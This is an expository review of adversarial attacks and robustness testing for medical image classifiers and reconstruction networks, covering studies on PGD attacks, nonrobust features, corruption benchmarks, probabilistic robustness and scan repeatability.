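Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, measured how accuracy falls as the budget grows. They trained VGG16, a standard image network, to tell cancer from non-cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. They also trained the same design on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly under PGD. The study's supplement scales pixel values from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.004 is about one grey level out of 255.

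| ε | CT | Mammogram | MRI | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.41 | 76.43 | 93.64 | 99.13 | 86.13 |
| 0.001 | 41.84 | 45.36 | 61.36 | 99.06 | 85.29 |
| 0.002 | 26.92 | 27.68 | 24.32 | 99.05 | 81.93 |
| 0.004 | 25.64 | 23.93 | 6.36 | 99.01 | 71.90 |
| 0.006 | 25.64 | 23.57 | 6.36 | 98.92 | 59.98 |

A later review by Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, gives accuracies of 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4% at ε = 0.004, which match the original study. In that study's abstract, the three numbers are easy to mistake for error rates because they come right after the statement that most images were misclassified.

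The numbers are correct, but they don't measure how well the models withstood the attack. The MRI model's accuracy stops falling at 6.36% and the mammogram model's at 23.57%, which are exactly their error rates before the attack (for MRI, 100 − 93.64). The CT model ends about one point above its own original error rate. Because there are only two possible answers, an attack that reversed every answer would produce this pattern by making the wrong answers right. On that reading, almost no correct answer stayed correct, and the MRI model has the lowest score only because it made the fewest mistakes before the attack. At ε = 0.001, the three models had lost similar amounts of accuracy, between 31 and 34 percentage points.

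Borra and colleagues take the results as a sign that the models rely on high-frequency patterns, meaning very fine detail. That may be true, but Joel and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test which patterns the models used.

The medical models failed on most images at budgets below 0.004, while comparable failure took budgets above 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.07 on MNIST. This gap is not enough to conclude that medical images are inherently fragile. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are only 28 × 28 and 32 × 32 pixels, and the linear example showed that the advantage of a worst-case change grows with the number of pixels. The CT and mammogram models were also wrong about a quarter of the time before any attack, so many of their images probably lay close to the decision boundary.

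Joel and colleagues then used the attack to find the smallest ε that changed the model's answer for each image, and they set aside the most sensitive 20% of the test set. Accuracy on the rest rose from 75.41% to 81.31% for CT, from 76.43% to 80.13% for mammograms and from 93.64% to 98.82% for MRI. They propose sending the sensitive images to a radiologist.

These figures imply that the CT model was right on only about 52% of the images set aside, hardly better than a coin toss. The sensitive fifth of the MRI images contained about 85% of the MRI model's errors. Sensitivity to an artificial change therefore predicted ordinary mistakes on unaltered scans, which is the study's best evidence that the attack measures something clinically relevant. But the study doesn't show that the attack is necessary, because it doesn't report whether a model's own confidence could pick out many of the same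 images more easily.

### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow and colleagues described how tiny effects add up over many pixels, but this cannot explain why one model is weaker than another with the same number of inputs. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for eye, chest and skin images, using images the same size as the ImageNet photographs in their comparison. A PGD attack with a change of at most 1/255 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero for the eye and chest models and to 0.43% for the skin model. They write that attacks on photographs often require more than 8/255.

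Some of that gap arises because the figure for photographs refers to targeted attacks, whereas the medical attacks only had to flip a two-way choice. In the group's chest X-ray results, accuracy under attack was lower when there were more possible labels. An untargeted single-step attack with a budget of 0.3/255 left 16.3% accuracy with two labels, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four.

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons why medical models might be weaker, one of which is texture. They mapped how strongly each pixel affects the loss and found that the sensitive area was much larger in some medical images than in photographs, perhaps because biological texture draws the network's response away from the lesion. They concede that this is only a partial explanation, since many photographs are highly textured too.

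"Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems" attributes the vulnerability of medical models mainly to their size, arguing that networks designed to recognize a thousand kinds of everyday object are too large for a simple medical task. As evidence, it reports that the patterns inside the network look simpler for medical images than for everyday ones, and that the loss rises much more steeply around them. But a steep loss is nearly the same thing as vulnerability, so it can't establish the cause. The study did not train smaller networks on the same images, which would have tested the explanation directly. Paschali and colleagues' results are evidence against it, since the compact MobileNet lost more accuracy under attack than either of the much deeper Inception networks, but they are not decisive because the three networks differ in more than size.

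A third explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. In the earlier scan of 50,176 pixels, disease might add a faint fixed pattern that brightens half of the pixels by 0.005 and darkens the other half by the same amount, while health does the reverse. If each pixel also has random noise of about 0.1, nobody could see the pattern. But a computer can average it over the whole image, which shrinks the noise by a factor of 224 to about 0.0004. The average is then close to +0.005 for disease or −0.005 for health, so the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker with ε = 0.01 can turn the +0.005 into −0.005 and reverse the diagnosis.

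*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls such a pattern a useful nonrobust feature. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two classes, and let f(x) now be a number computed from the image x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for every image. A useful nonrobust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

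To find out whether real datasets contain such features, the group ran an experiment with deliberately wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take each training image and choose another class at random.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the chosen class.
4. Relabel the image with that class. A picture of a dog that still looks like a dog now has the label "cat".
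5. Train a new network on the relabelled images alone, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful. But it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary images on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. The researchers then replaced the random choice with a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled a cat. Visible shapes were now consistently paired with the wrong label, yet the new networks still reached 43.7% and 64.4%. They could only have learned the right classes from patterns that people do not notice. This also explains transfer, because two networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same patterns.

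In the reverse experiment, the group rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network gained some resistance, although the number of pixels and the training method had not changed. This is evidence against high dimension as a complete explanation, but it is weaker than it first seemed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and found that such a network kept 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

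Crawford and colleagues also argue that some adversarial examples exploit no pattern in the data. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered image also changed the output of four others, trained identically from different random starting points. If it did, the attack had probably changed a pattern in the image that all the networks had learned from the data. If it did not, they called the example an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks limited to small changes were bugs, while most attacks allowed larger changes exploited shared patterns. Very small changes are enough to make medical models fail, so bugs may account for many of their failures, but the researchers did not test medical images.

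### Invisible patterns in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes X-rays, CT slices and tissue samples. They altered each training image with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255, relabelled it with a randomly chosen class, and trained a new network from scratch.

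The new networks beat chance on all five tasks. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, their balanced accuracy (which gives each class equal weight) was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. To a specialist, every training set would have looked like ordinary images with scrambled labels.

The researchers then measured what a model loses without these patterns. They used adversarial training to reduce a third set of networks' reliance on them, and tested all the networks on clean images and on copies altered by changes such as blur, noise, contrast shifts and compression. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on two tasks. OctMNIST contains cross-sectional scans of the retina.

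| Task and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered performance on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised performance on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on every task except PneumoniaMNIST. Nobody had optimised these corruptions to cause errors, so the result supports Wiedeman and Wang's claim that a model that fails under attack may also fail when recording conditions change.

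The link is still indirect, because adversarial training may do more than remove nonrobust features, and a network that has learned to ignore small pixel changes has an obvious advantage with noise and blur. The researchers acknowledge that they used artificial corruptions and images of only 32 × 32 pixels, and that ordinary training might have done better if it had included similar corruptions.

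### Whether using invisible signal is a defect

A pattern is not suspect merely because people can't see it. Radiologists want software partly because it can detect things they can't. Ilyas and colleagues note that ears and tails are no more natural to a classifier than any other predictive pattern. They conclude that vulnerability to adversarial examples is a "human" phenomenon that arises because people, not the data, decide which images count as similar.

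The source of the pattern matters more. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible patterns that accompany meaningful features from patterns that are artefacts of a dataset. A fine texture in an X-ray might come from diseased tissue, in which case a model that uses it has learned something about the disease. But the texture might instead come from the portable machine that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. The texture would then predict disease equally well inside that hospital, but not at all in a clinic that uses one machine for everyone. Both patterns would pass the relabelling test, and an attacker could overwrite either of them.

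In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter criterion, that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, they divided the accuracy each type of feature gave by the accuracy the full images gave, and took the lowest result across four ways of learning. Robust features scored 0.791 and nonrobust ones 0.307, so they regard nonrobust features as shortcuts. This criterion seems too strict for medicine. A network trained to fill in missing patches could ignore a faint texture that marks a tumour, because the texture contributes almost nothing to that task, but the texture would be just as diagnostic.

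A better criterion is whether the pattern still indicates the same diagnosis wherever the hospital intends to use the model. Mouton and colleagues similarly would keep nonrobust features if the only goal is accuracy on images like the training set, but avoid them where conditions will shift or where safety and interpretation matter most. They add that doctors can't check a diagnosis based on an invisible and fragile pattern, though they don't know whether doctors would give up some accuracy for a diagnosis they can check.

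A model gains nothing by depending on fragile patterns if it can be equally accurate without them. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, adversarial training caused no significant loss of AUC when the models were trained on a large set of X-rays and used separate internal normalisation for real and adversarial images. The resistant models also performed well on 22,433 X-rays from another institution.

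### A model that judges CT protocols

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studies software that nobody has an evident motive to attack. Hospitals try to use as little radiation in CT as they can while keeping the images good enough for diagnosis. To judge a scanner setting, they can scan a plastic block containing faint cylinders and ask people to find the cylinders. A "model observer" is software that replaces those people. The one in this study is a U-Net trained on human judgements of 30,000 images, taken at eight dose levels, with cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. It gives a confidence score from 0 to 3 that a cylinder is present and marks its position.

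The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever it changed the model's answer, so they tested consistency directly. The single-step attack changed up to 75% of the confidence scores with invisible alterations. It changed about 25% of the positions with small alterations and 42% with moderate ones. A slower attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that works, succeeded about half the time on each task.

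The researchers then compared 93 measures of intensity and texture before and after the attack, in 723 pairs of images. Most barely changed. The clearest exception was "cluster shade", which describes how unevenly the grey levels of neighbouring pixels are distributed. It rose by about 35% when the single-step attack changed the score. It is awkward for this model to depend on fine texture, because its purpose is to compare doses and a lower dose makes a CT image grainier.

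Adversarial training cut the success rate of the slower attack on confidence scores from 52% to 7% without measurably reducing agreement with the human observers. Unlike the networks in Mouton and colleagues' study, this one became less sensitive with no visible drawback, so it is reasonable to call the sensitivity a defect. The researchers did not show that the sensitivity had ever caused a wrong judgement about a protocol. All the images came from one scanner and one plastic block, so they offer no evidence about how the model would behave on another machine.

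### Errors in reconstructed scans

An MRI scanner records measurements, and software computes an image from them. A neural network can learn to do this from fewer measurements, which shortens the scan. If x is the true image, A the measuring process and f the reconstruction, then the scanner records Ax and the doctor sees f(Ax). In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) searched for a small change r to the image that makes f(Ax + Ar) as different as possible from f(Ax).

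"On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI" (2020) reports tests of six neural networks that reconstruct MRI and CT images. Barely visible changes produced serious artefacts in several of them. A heart-shaped detail that the researchers had placed in one brain image vanished as the change grew. The worst artefacts were so odd that a clinician would reject the image, but some of the milder ones looked like plausible anatomy. A classical method without a neural network handled the same altered inputs well.

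The researchers made two of their findings without searching for a worst case. First, they added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images as stand-ins for a small tumour. One CT network erased them completely, while the MRI network Deep MRI reproduced them clearly, although its training images had contained nothing similar. Second, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to improve the picture, but the quality fell for three networks. Some scanners let the operator change the number of measurements for every scan, so this could happen in routine use.

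Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, objected that Antun and colleagues had compared networks with a classical method unfairly, because they had designed their tiny changes only against the networks. Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks and attacked both these and total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for the image with the least variation between neighbouring pixels that still fits the measurements. In every scenario, they found networks at least as robust as the classical method. Worst-case noise did more damage than random noise to both kinds of method, so this difference is not unique to neural networks.

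Genzel and colleagues blame some of the reported instability on training with noise-free measurements, and found that adding random noise during training was an effective remedy. Noise-free training can't explain every case, since Antun and colleagues describe one of their unstable networks, AUTOMAP, as trained on noisy data. Genzel and colleagues claim only that fairly standard methods can produce stable networks, not that all networks are stable.

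Antun and three co-authors gave a theoretical account in *The troublesome kernel* (2020). Suppose that two images, x without a lesion and x' with one, produce measurements that differ by at most η. Suppose also that the network reconstructs each image to within η. Its two outputs must then differ by at least ‖x − x'‖ − 2η, where ‖x − x'‖ is the ℓ2 distance between the images, although its inputs differ by no more than η. The slope of f between them is therefore at least

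(‖x − x'‖ − 2η)/η.

If the images differ by 1 and η is 0.01, the slope is at least 98, and noise of 0.01 in the measurements can add or remove the lesion. This holds for any reconstruction method. A network cannot be stable and also recover all the details that the scanner barely measured. A failed test here may therefore mean that a network has been filling in detail the measurements do not support.

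### Whether the worst case would occur in a clinic

No ordinary process in a hospital searches for the most harmful change to an image, as an optimiser does. Paschali and colleagues admit that their adversarial images may not occur in naturally acquired data. Ma and colleagues found that attacks developed for photographs shifted a medical model's response to areas unrelated to the lesion. They advise care in using such examples to evaluate medical models.

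The case for unreliability depends on models that are weak under attack also being weak in ordinary use, even if the exact worst-case image never turns up. The evidence for that is mixed. Joel and colleagues' sensitive images were more often misclassified without any attack, and Mouton and colleagues' resistant models performed better under most corruptions. But PneumoniaMNIST was an exception, and U-Net handled random noise far better than SegNet but did no better under attack.

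Crawford and colleagues' work suggests a way to sort the failures. They applied the small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes used in the network's training to adversarial images made with a budget of 16/255. Images from ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but when the researchers had designed the images to fool only one network, 86% went back to the correct label. A failure is unlikely to trouble a clinic for long if it disappears when someone retakes the picture at a slightly different angle. Failures that persist deserve more attention, although the test does not measure how often ordinary scans would trigger them.

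*The troublesome kernel* also proves that, under certain conditions, the unstable measurements fill a region around a point. Random noise could then produce one by chance, but in a space with thousands of dimensions this may still be extremely improbable. In their original study, Antun and colleagues wrote that harmful artefacts may turn out to be rare, and that finding out would require large statistical tests of each network, repeated for every sampling pattern and image size.

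## The case for testing ordinary variation instead

Some researchers want medical software to be tested mainly with large statistical tests of the kind Antun and colleagues called for. They reason that blurred photographs, unfamiliar scanners and repeat scans are far more common in patient care than computed noise patterns.

### Objections to the standard test

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this case more generally in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody could see, and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone who wants to stream a boxing match past a copyright filter can visibly crop the picture, because viewers won't mind. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce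 the small-budget test in 2014 as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder problems, but this had not happened by 2018.

The group also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. The skin classifier in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment misclassified 12.4% of unaltered images. A dishonest dermatologist could therefore submit many images of harmless moles and collect the fee for any that the software classified as malignant. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this easier.

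These objections concern security. Gilmer and colleagues accept that errors found by an optimiser are still errors and worth removing, so their paper does little to weaken the argument about unreliable models. They recommend testing accuracy under kinds of change that were not included in the model's training.

Medical advocates hold software to the standard doctors expect of any measuring instrument. *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening* compares software that looks for precancer in photographs of the cervix to a thermometer, which should give a consistent reading when used again on the same person. It asks developers to measure and report agreement on near-duplicate photographs before anyone uses the software to make clinical decisions. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* criticizes developers for rarely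 assessing this agreement and so producing models that clinics cannot use.

### Probabilistic robustness

The measure that suits this view is probabilistic robustness. For an image x and a stated distribution D of changes, it is

PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = f(x)], with δ drawn from D.

A single failure violates the worst-case requirement, but it only lowers the score in a test of ordinary variation. The distribution of changes, D, is part of the definition of that score, so a result of 98% means little unless the tester also reports which changes were possible, how severe they were and how often each occurred. For medical images, the relevant changes include the following:

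| Change | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Noise | Low radiation dose, sensor electronics, scattered sound waves in ultrasound |
| Blur | Poor focus, or movement of the patient or camera |
| Compression | Saving the image in a format such as JPEG |
| Exposure | Lighting, brightness and contrast settings |
| Positioning | The body or camera shifts between pictures |
| Scanner model | Different hardware and image processing |
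| Repeated scan | Several of the above at once, in the same patient |

A program can simulate the first four fairly well, but it can simulate positioning only crudely, by shifting or rotating the image. Differences between scanners are harder to simulate because they also come from software settings. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) surveyed British machines in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* because software trained on images processed one way may do worse on images processed another way.

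### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a test set with artificial versions of such changes added. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built one, *MedMNIST-C*, from 12 datasets covering nine imaging techniques, and chose the changes to suit each technique. Tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, skin images get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves, and X-rays get several kinds of noise. Each change has five levels of severity. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over all 12 datasets.

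| Model | Unaltered | Corrupted | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |

Someone choosing a model by its accuracy on unaltered images would pick VGG16, which scores 1.6 points higher than ViT-B (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches). On corrupted images, VGG16 scores 6.1 points lower than ViT-B, and DenseNet121 drops from second place to fourth.

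Di Salvo and colleagues counted correct answers. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao instead estimated probabilistic robustness in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (July 2026), using one MedMNIST v2 dataset, PathMNIST, which has nine classes of colorectal tissue. They tested two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, under six corruptions: defocus, motion blur, stain, colour saturation, pixelation and changes in brightness.

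ResNet-18 labelled 90.68% of unaltered images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 76.83% when images were darkened, 66.03% under defocus, 62.84% when images were brightened, and 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images and did better under defocus, at 72.32%, but Zhang and colleagues note that its advantage was not consistent. It led by half a percentage point under motion blur and trailed by 0.14 percentage points under saturation (76.89% against 77.03%). Gaps that small are practically ties, so MedMNIST-C is much better evidence that accuracy and stability can rank models differently.

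The study also defines its measure inconsistently. The text describes the probability that the prediction stays unchanged, but the formula counts how often the prediction matches the true label. If the model misreads an image the same way every time, its output is perfectly consistent, but the image scores zero. The two measures can differ by a large amount. If the averages cover all test images, ResNet-18 was right on 66.03% of defocused images and wrong on 9.32% of the originals. Depending on how those groups overlap, between about 57% and 75% of its labels stayed the same after defocus.

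### Ten thousand changes without a flip

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 independent changes to one scan from D, and the label never flips. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, after n tests without a failure, the tester can be equally confident that the rate is below 3/n. With 300 tests, that limit is only 1%.

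An adversarial example may still exist. Suppose D is the same coin-toss noise of 0.01 per pixel, applied to the 50,176-pixel scan read by the linear classifier from the beginning. To flip the label, the score would have to move about 134 times as far as this noise typically moves it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance of that is below 1 in 10^3,894, so in practice drawing more noise will never flip the label. Yet one of the 2^50,176 possible noise patterns is the attacker's, and it reverses the diagnosis.

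Both statements are true because one concerns the share of patterns that flip the label and the other concerns whether any such pattern exists. Which one matters depends on where the pattern comes from. Sensor noise produces patterns more or less at random, so a hospital worried about noise needs to know the share. A clinic that profits from a wrong answer can compute the pattern it wants, so an insurer needs to know whether one exists and how easy it is to find. Goodfellow makes this point in a dissent printed inside Gilmer and colleagues' paper. The errors that the fast gradient sign method finds take up no volume among possible images, but an attacker can reach them reliably.

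The 0.03% also applies only to this scan and this D. An average failure rate of 1% across many patients could mean that every patient runs a 1% risk, or that one patient in a hundred has a scan whose label flips almost every time. In the second case, the useful response is to find those scans and show them to a radiologist. A tester can tell the two cases apart by reporting the rate for each image.

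### Imaging the same patient twice

Simulations depend on the tester's choice of D. If a clinic images the same patient twice, the differences between the images are real, so the tester doesn't have to guess what they look like.

Running the software twice on one stored file is a much easier test. *Automated interstitial lung abnormalities detection at CT* reports a lung system that gives identical scores for the same scan. But in *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Samsung's S-Detect on 398 stored images of breast nodules, then again at least four weeks later, and seven results (1.8%) changed, all from benign to malignant. Surgical specimens showed that five of the seven were new false alarms and two were cancers that the first run had missed. The researchers attribute the changes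 to the system itself, but an operator placed a cursor on the nodule by hand each time, and a slightly different position could also explain them.

New images produce far more disagreement. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* compares the grades software gave to two photographs of the same woman's cervix, taken at the same visit. The possible grades were normal, indeterminate and precancer. In *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans*, Bunk, Bruins Slot and colleagues (2026) used commercial Siemens software to look for signs of disease other than lung cancer in pairs of chest scans from 1,436 people in a Dutch-Belgian screening trial. Each person had both scans on the same scanner, an average of 85 days apart.

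| Finding | Possible grades | Grade changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical precancer (photographs) | 3 | 21.5% |
| Coronary calcium (CT) | 4 | 27.4% |
| Emphysema (CT) | 4 | 17.7% |
| Osteopenia, or low bone density (CT) | 2 | 3.2% |
| Widened aorta (CT) | 2 | 2.4% |

Most of these changes were small. In the CT study, 99% were to a neighbouring grade. Among the 920 Zambian women with two gradable photographs, only 23 were graded normal on one and precancer on the other. But the software graded 245 women as precancer on at least one photograph, and 75 of them (31%) got a lower grade on the other. For those 75 women, the software's result would depend on which photograph the nurse used.

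The figure for the aorta overstates how consistent the software was, because few people had the condition and both results were normal in most pairs of scans. The software found a widened aorta in 4.2% of people on the first scan and 3.6% on the second. Results changed for 2.4% of people, so only about 2.7% can have had the finding both times. Roughly a third of those flagged on the first scan were therefore clear on the second.

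Some of the changes might reflect real disease, although Bunk and colleagues expected little to develop in under 120 days. The study also understates the variation, because a reader first checked suspicious measurements and removed the faulty ones, which affected up to 6.6% of pairs. Better equipment improves agreement. *Repeatability of AI-based, automatic measurement of vertebral and cardiovascular imaging biomarkers* reports an agreement of 0.973 for coronary calcium volume on a newer scanner, compared with 0.931 in the older trial, where 1 is perfect.

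Changing the machine can matter more than repeating the scan. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three models of machine. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers simulated a programme that recalls every woman whose mammogram scores 23 or more. The software missed 2 of the 62 cancers that radiologists had detected on the Siemens machine, 2 of the 20 on the GE machine and 12 of the 33 on the Philips machine. With a lower threshold for the Philips machine, it still missed 8 of the 33.

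Each machine examined different women, so the study doesn't show any one patient's result changing. But Philips scores were still about ten points lower after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences. An executive at the software company told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which would explain the gap. Scanning the same specimen on several machines is a cleaner design. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* sets out such a comparison for prostate biopsies, using 287 slides and five scanners.

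### Whether resistance to attack carries over

If models that resist attacks also coped better with ordinary variation, a single test could serve both purposes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two kinds of failure have the same origin. For a linear classifier the link is exact. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel flips the label in a fraction μ of draws. The nearest error then lies at an ℓ2 distance of

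−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1% that point is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and noise of this strength typically moves it by 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. An error rate of just 1% in noise therefore implies an adversarial example 24 times closer than the noise itself. When the researchers searched for errors with PGD in several networks trained on photographs, most turned up at about the distance that the linear formula predicts.

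The link is less reassuring for a model that has passed a noise test, because the model could still fail under an invisible attack. If it makes no errors in ten thousand noisy draws, its error rate μ could still be 0.03%, for which the formula gives an error at a distance of 3.43σ, or 0.34 when σ = 0.1. Spread evenly over 50,176 pixels, that is a change of about 0.0015 per pixel, less than half a grey level.

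Training experiments partly support the idea that adversarial errors and errors on noisy images have a common origin. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made models more resistant to noise and blur, and training on noisy images gave some resistance to attack. Several published defences that stronger attacks had already defeated also failed to improve accuracy in noise. Mouton and colleagues' results on medical images mostly agree with these findings.

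Changes in contrast are a clear exception. Under the most severe contrast change, Ford and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one only 55.3%. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues similarly found that models trained only against adversarial examples stayed sensitive to contrast shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. Models trained against both kinds of change did better. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of 15 corruptions of handwritten digits, also reports that earlier adversarial defences do not solve the benchmark. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier that was then most robust to attacks limited to small changes. They drew randomly oriented lines across its images and needed a median of six tries to produce an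 error.

The size and shape of the changes probably explain the pattern. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to changing each pixel by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the contrast around mid-grey changes a white pixel by 0.25 and shifts all the bright pixels in the same direction, so their effects need not cancel. Adversarial training included no changes like this. On this evidence, resistance to attack predicts tolerance of fine noise and blur reasonably well, but is a poor predictor of tolerance to changes in exposure or scanner.

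Even where resistance carries over, worse performance on clean images may outweigh the benefit. Gilmer and colleagues recommend accounting for how often each condition occurs when comparing models, and give an example in which a defended model is better only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation can be applied to Mouton and colleagues' results. On PathMNIST, adversarial training lowered the score on clean images by 12.47 points and raised it on corrupted ones by 20.89, so it helps overall only if more than 37% of a laboratory's images are as poor as the corrupted set. For the retinal scans of OctMNIST, the break-even point is 24%.

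### What sampling can miss

A test that samples from D can't measure how a model handles changes that D leaves out. Ford and colleagues found an example by accident. They had trained a photograph classifier on noisy images, and it was 57% accurate under heavy noise. On the same kind of noisy images after JPEG compression, its accuracy was 10%. It identified one noisy picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but identified the compressed copy, which looks almost the same, as a submarine. Nobody had designed the compression to cause errors, and testing only on uncompressed noisy images would have missed the problem.

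Developers can also train for the benchmark. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on their own corruptions and raised its AUC on the corrupted test images by an average of 9.2 points. When they left the category being tested, such as blur, out of the training, the gain was only 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 points from a generic method that uses no medical knowledge. More than half of the improvement depended on training on the kind of change being tested, which is a good reason to follow Gilmer and colleagues' advice to hold some changes back.

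Probabilistic robustness also gives every flip the same weight. An artefact that makes the model miss a tumour in one scan out of 10,000 lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, and so does an equally rare but harmless change between neighbouring grades of emphysema. A tester who samples 300 scans has about a 3% chance of seeing the artefact at all. A worst-case search might find it sooner, but would not show how rare it is.

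## Which inputs count as similar

Worst-case searches and random sampling both start from a set of changes that should not affect the output. If the tester chooses that set badly, even a thorough search covers the wrong inputs. Two inputs are clinically equivalent if they should lead to the same clinical conclusion, and this is the kind of similarity that matters to a patient. No formula measures it directly, so researchers usually substitute a numerical distance.

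Suppose a chest X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, shows a nodule that covers 6 × 6 pixels and is 0.1 brighter than the tissue around it. One copy is 0.2 brighter everywhere, and the nodule stands out as clearly as before. In another, someone has painted over the nodule with the surrounding grey.

| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image brighter by 0.2 | 0.2 | 44.8 | Same |
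| Nodule painted over | 0.1 | 0.6 | Different |

Removing the nodule is a smaller change than the harmless brightening by both distances. Any budget large enough to include the brightening therefore also includes the removal, and a model that passed the test at that budget would have to report a nodule in an image without one. A much smaller budget avoids this problem, but then the test doesn't cover brightness.

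A better distance formula is unlikely to solve this in general. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with the correct labels if every image is closer to all the images that share its label than to any image that doesn't. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. A program that had one could label every new scan correctly without a separate classifier, by storing one correctly labelled scan for each diagnosis and giving each new scan the label of the nearest stored one.

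Researchers therefore settle for changes that are probably harmless in one kind of data, and some then check the results with clinicians.

### Allowed changes for different data

One option is to count two images as similar if they differ in only a few pixels, however much those pixels change. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, altered between one and three pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels allows about 842 billion different one-pixel changes, too many to try, so they used an evolutionary search. It starts with 100 random candidates, each giving a position and a new pixel value. In each round, it makes new candidates by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps a new one only if it fools the classifier better than the one it would replace. The search runs for up to 100 rounds. It is a black-box attack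 because it needs only the classifier's confidence scores.

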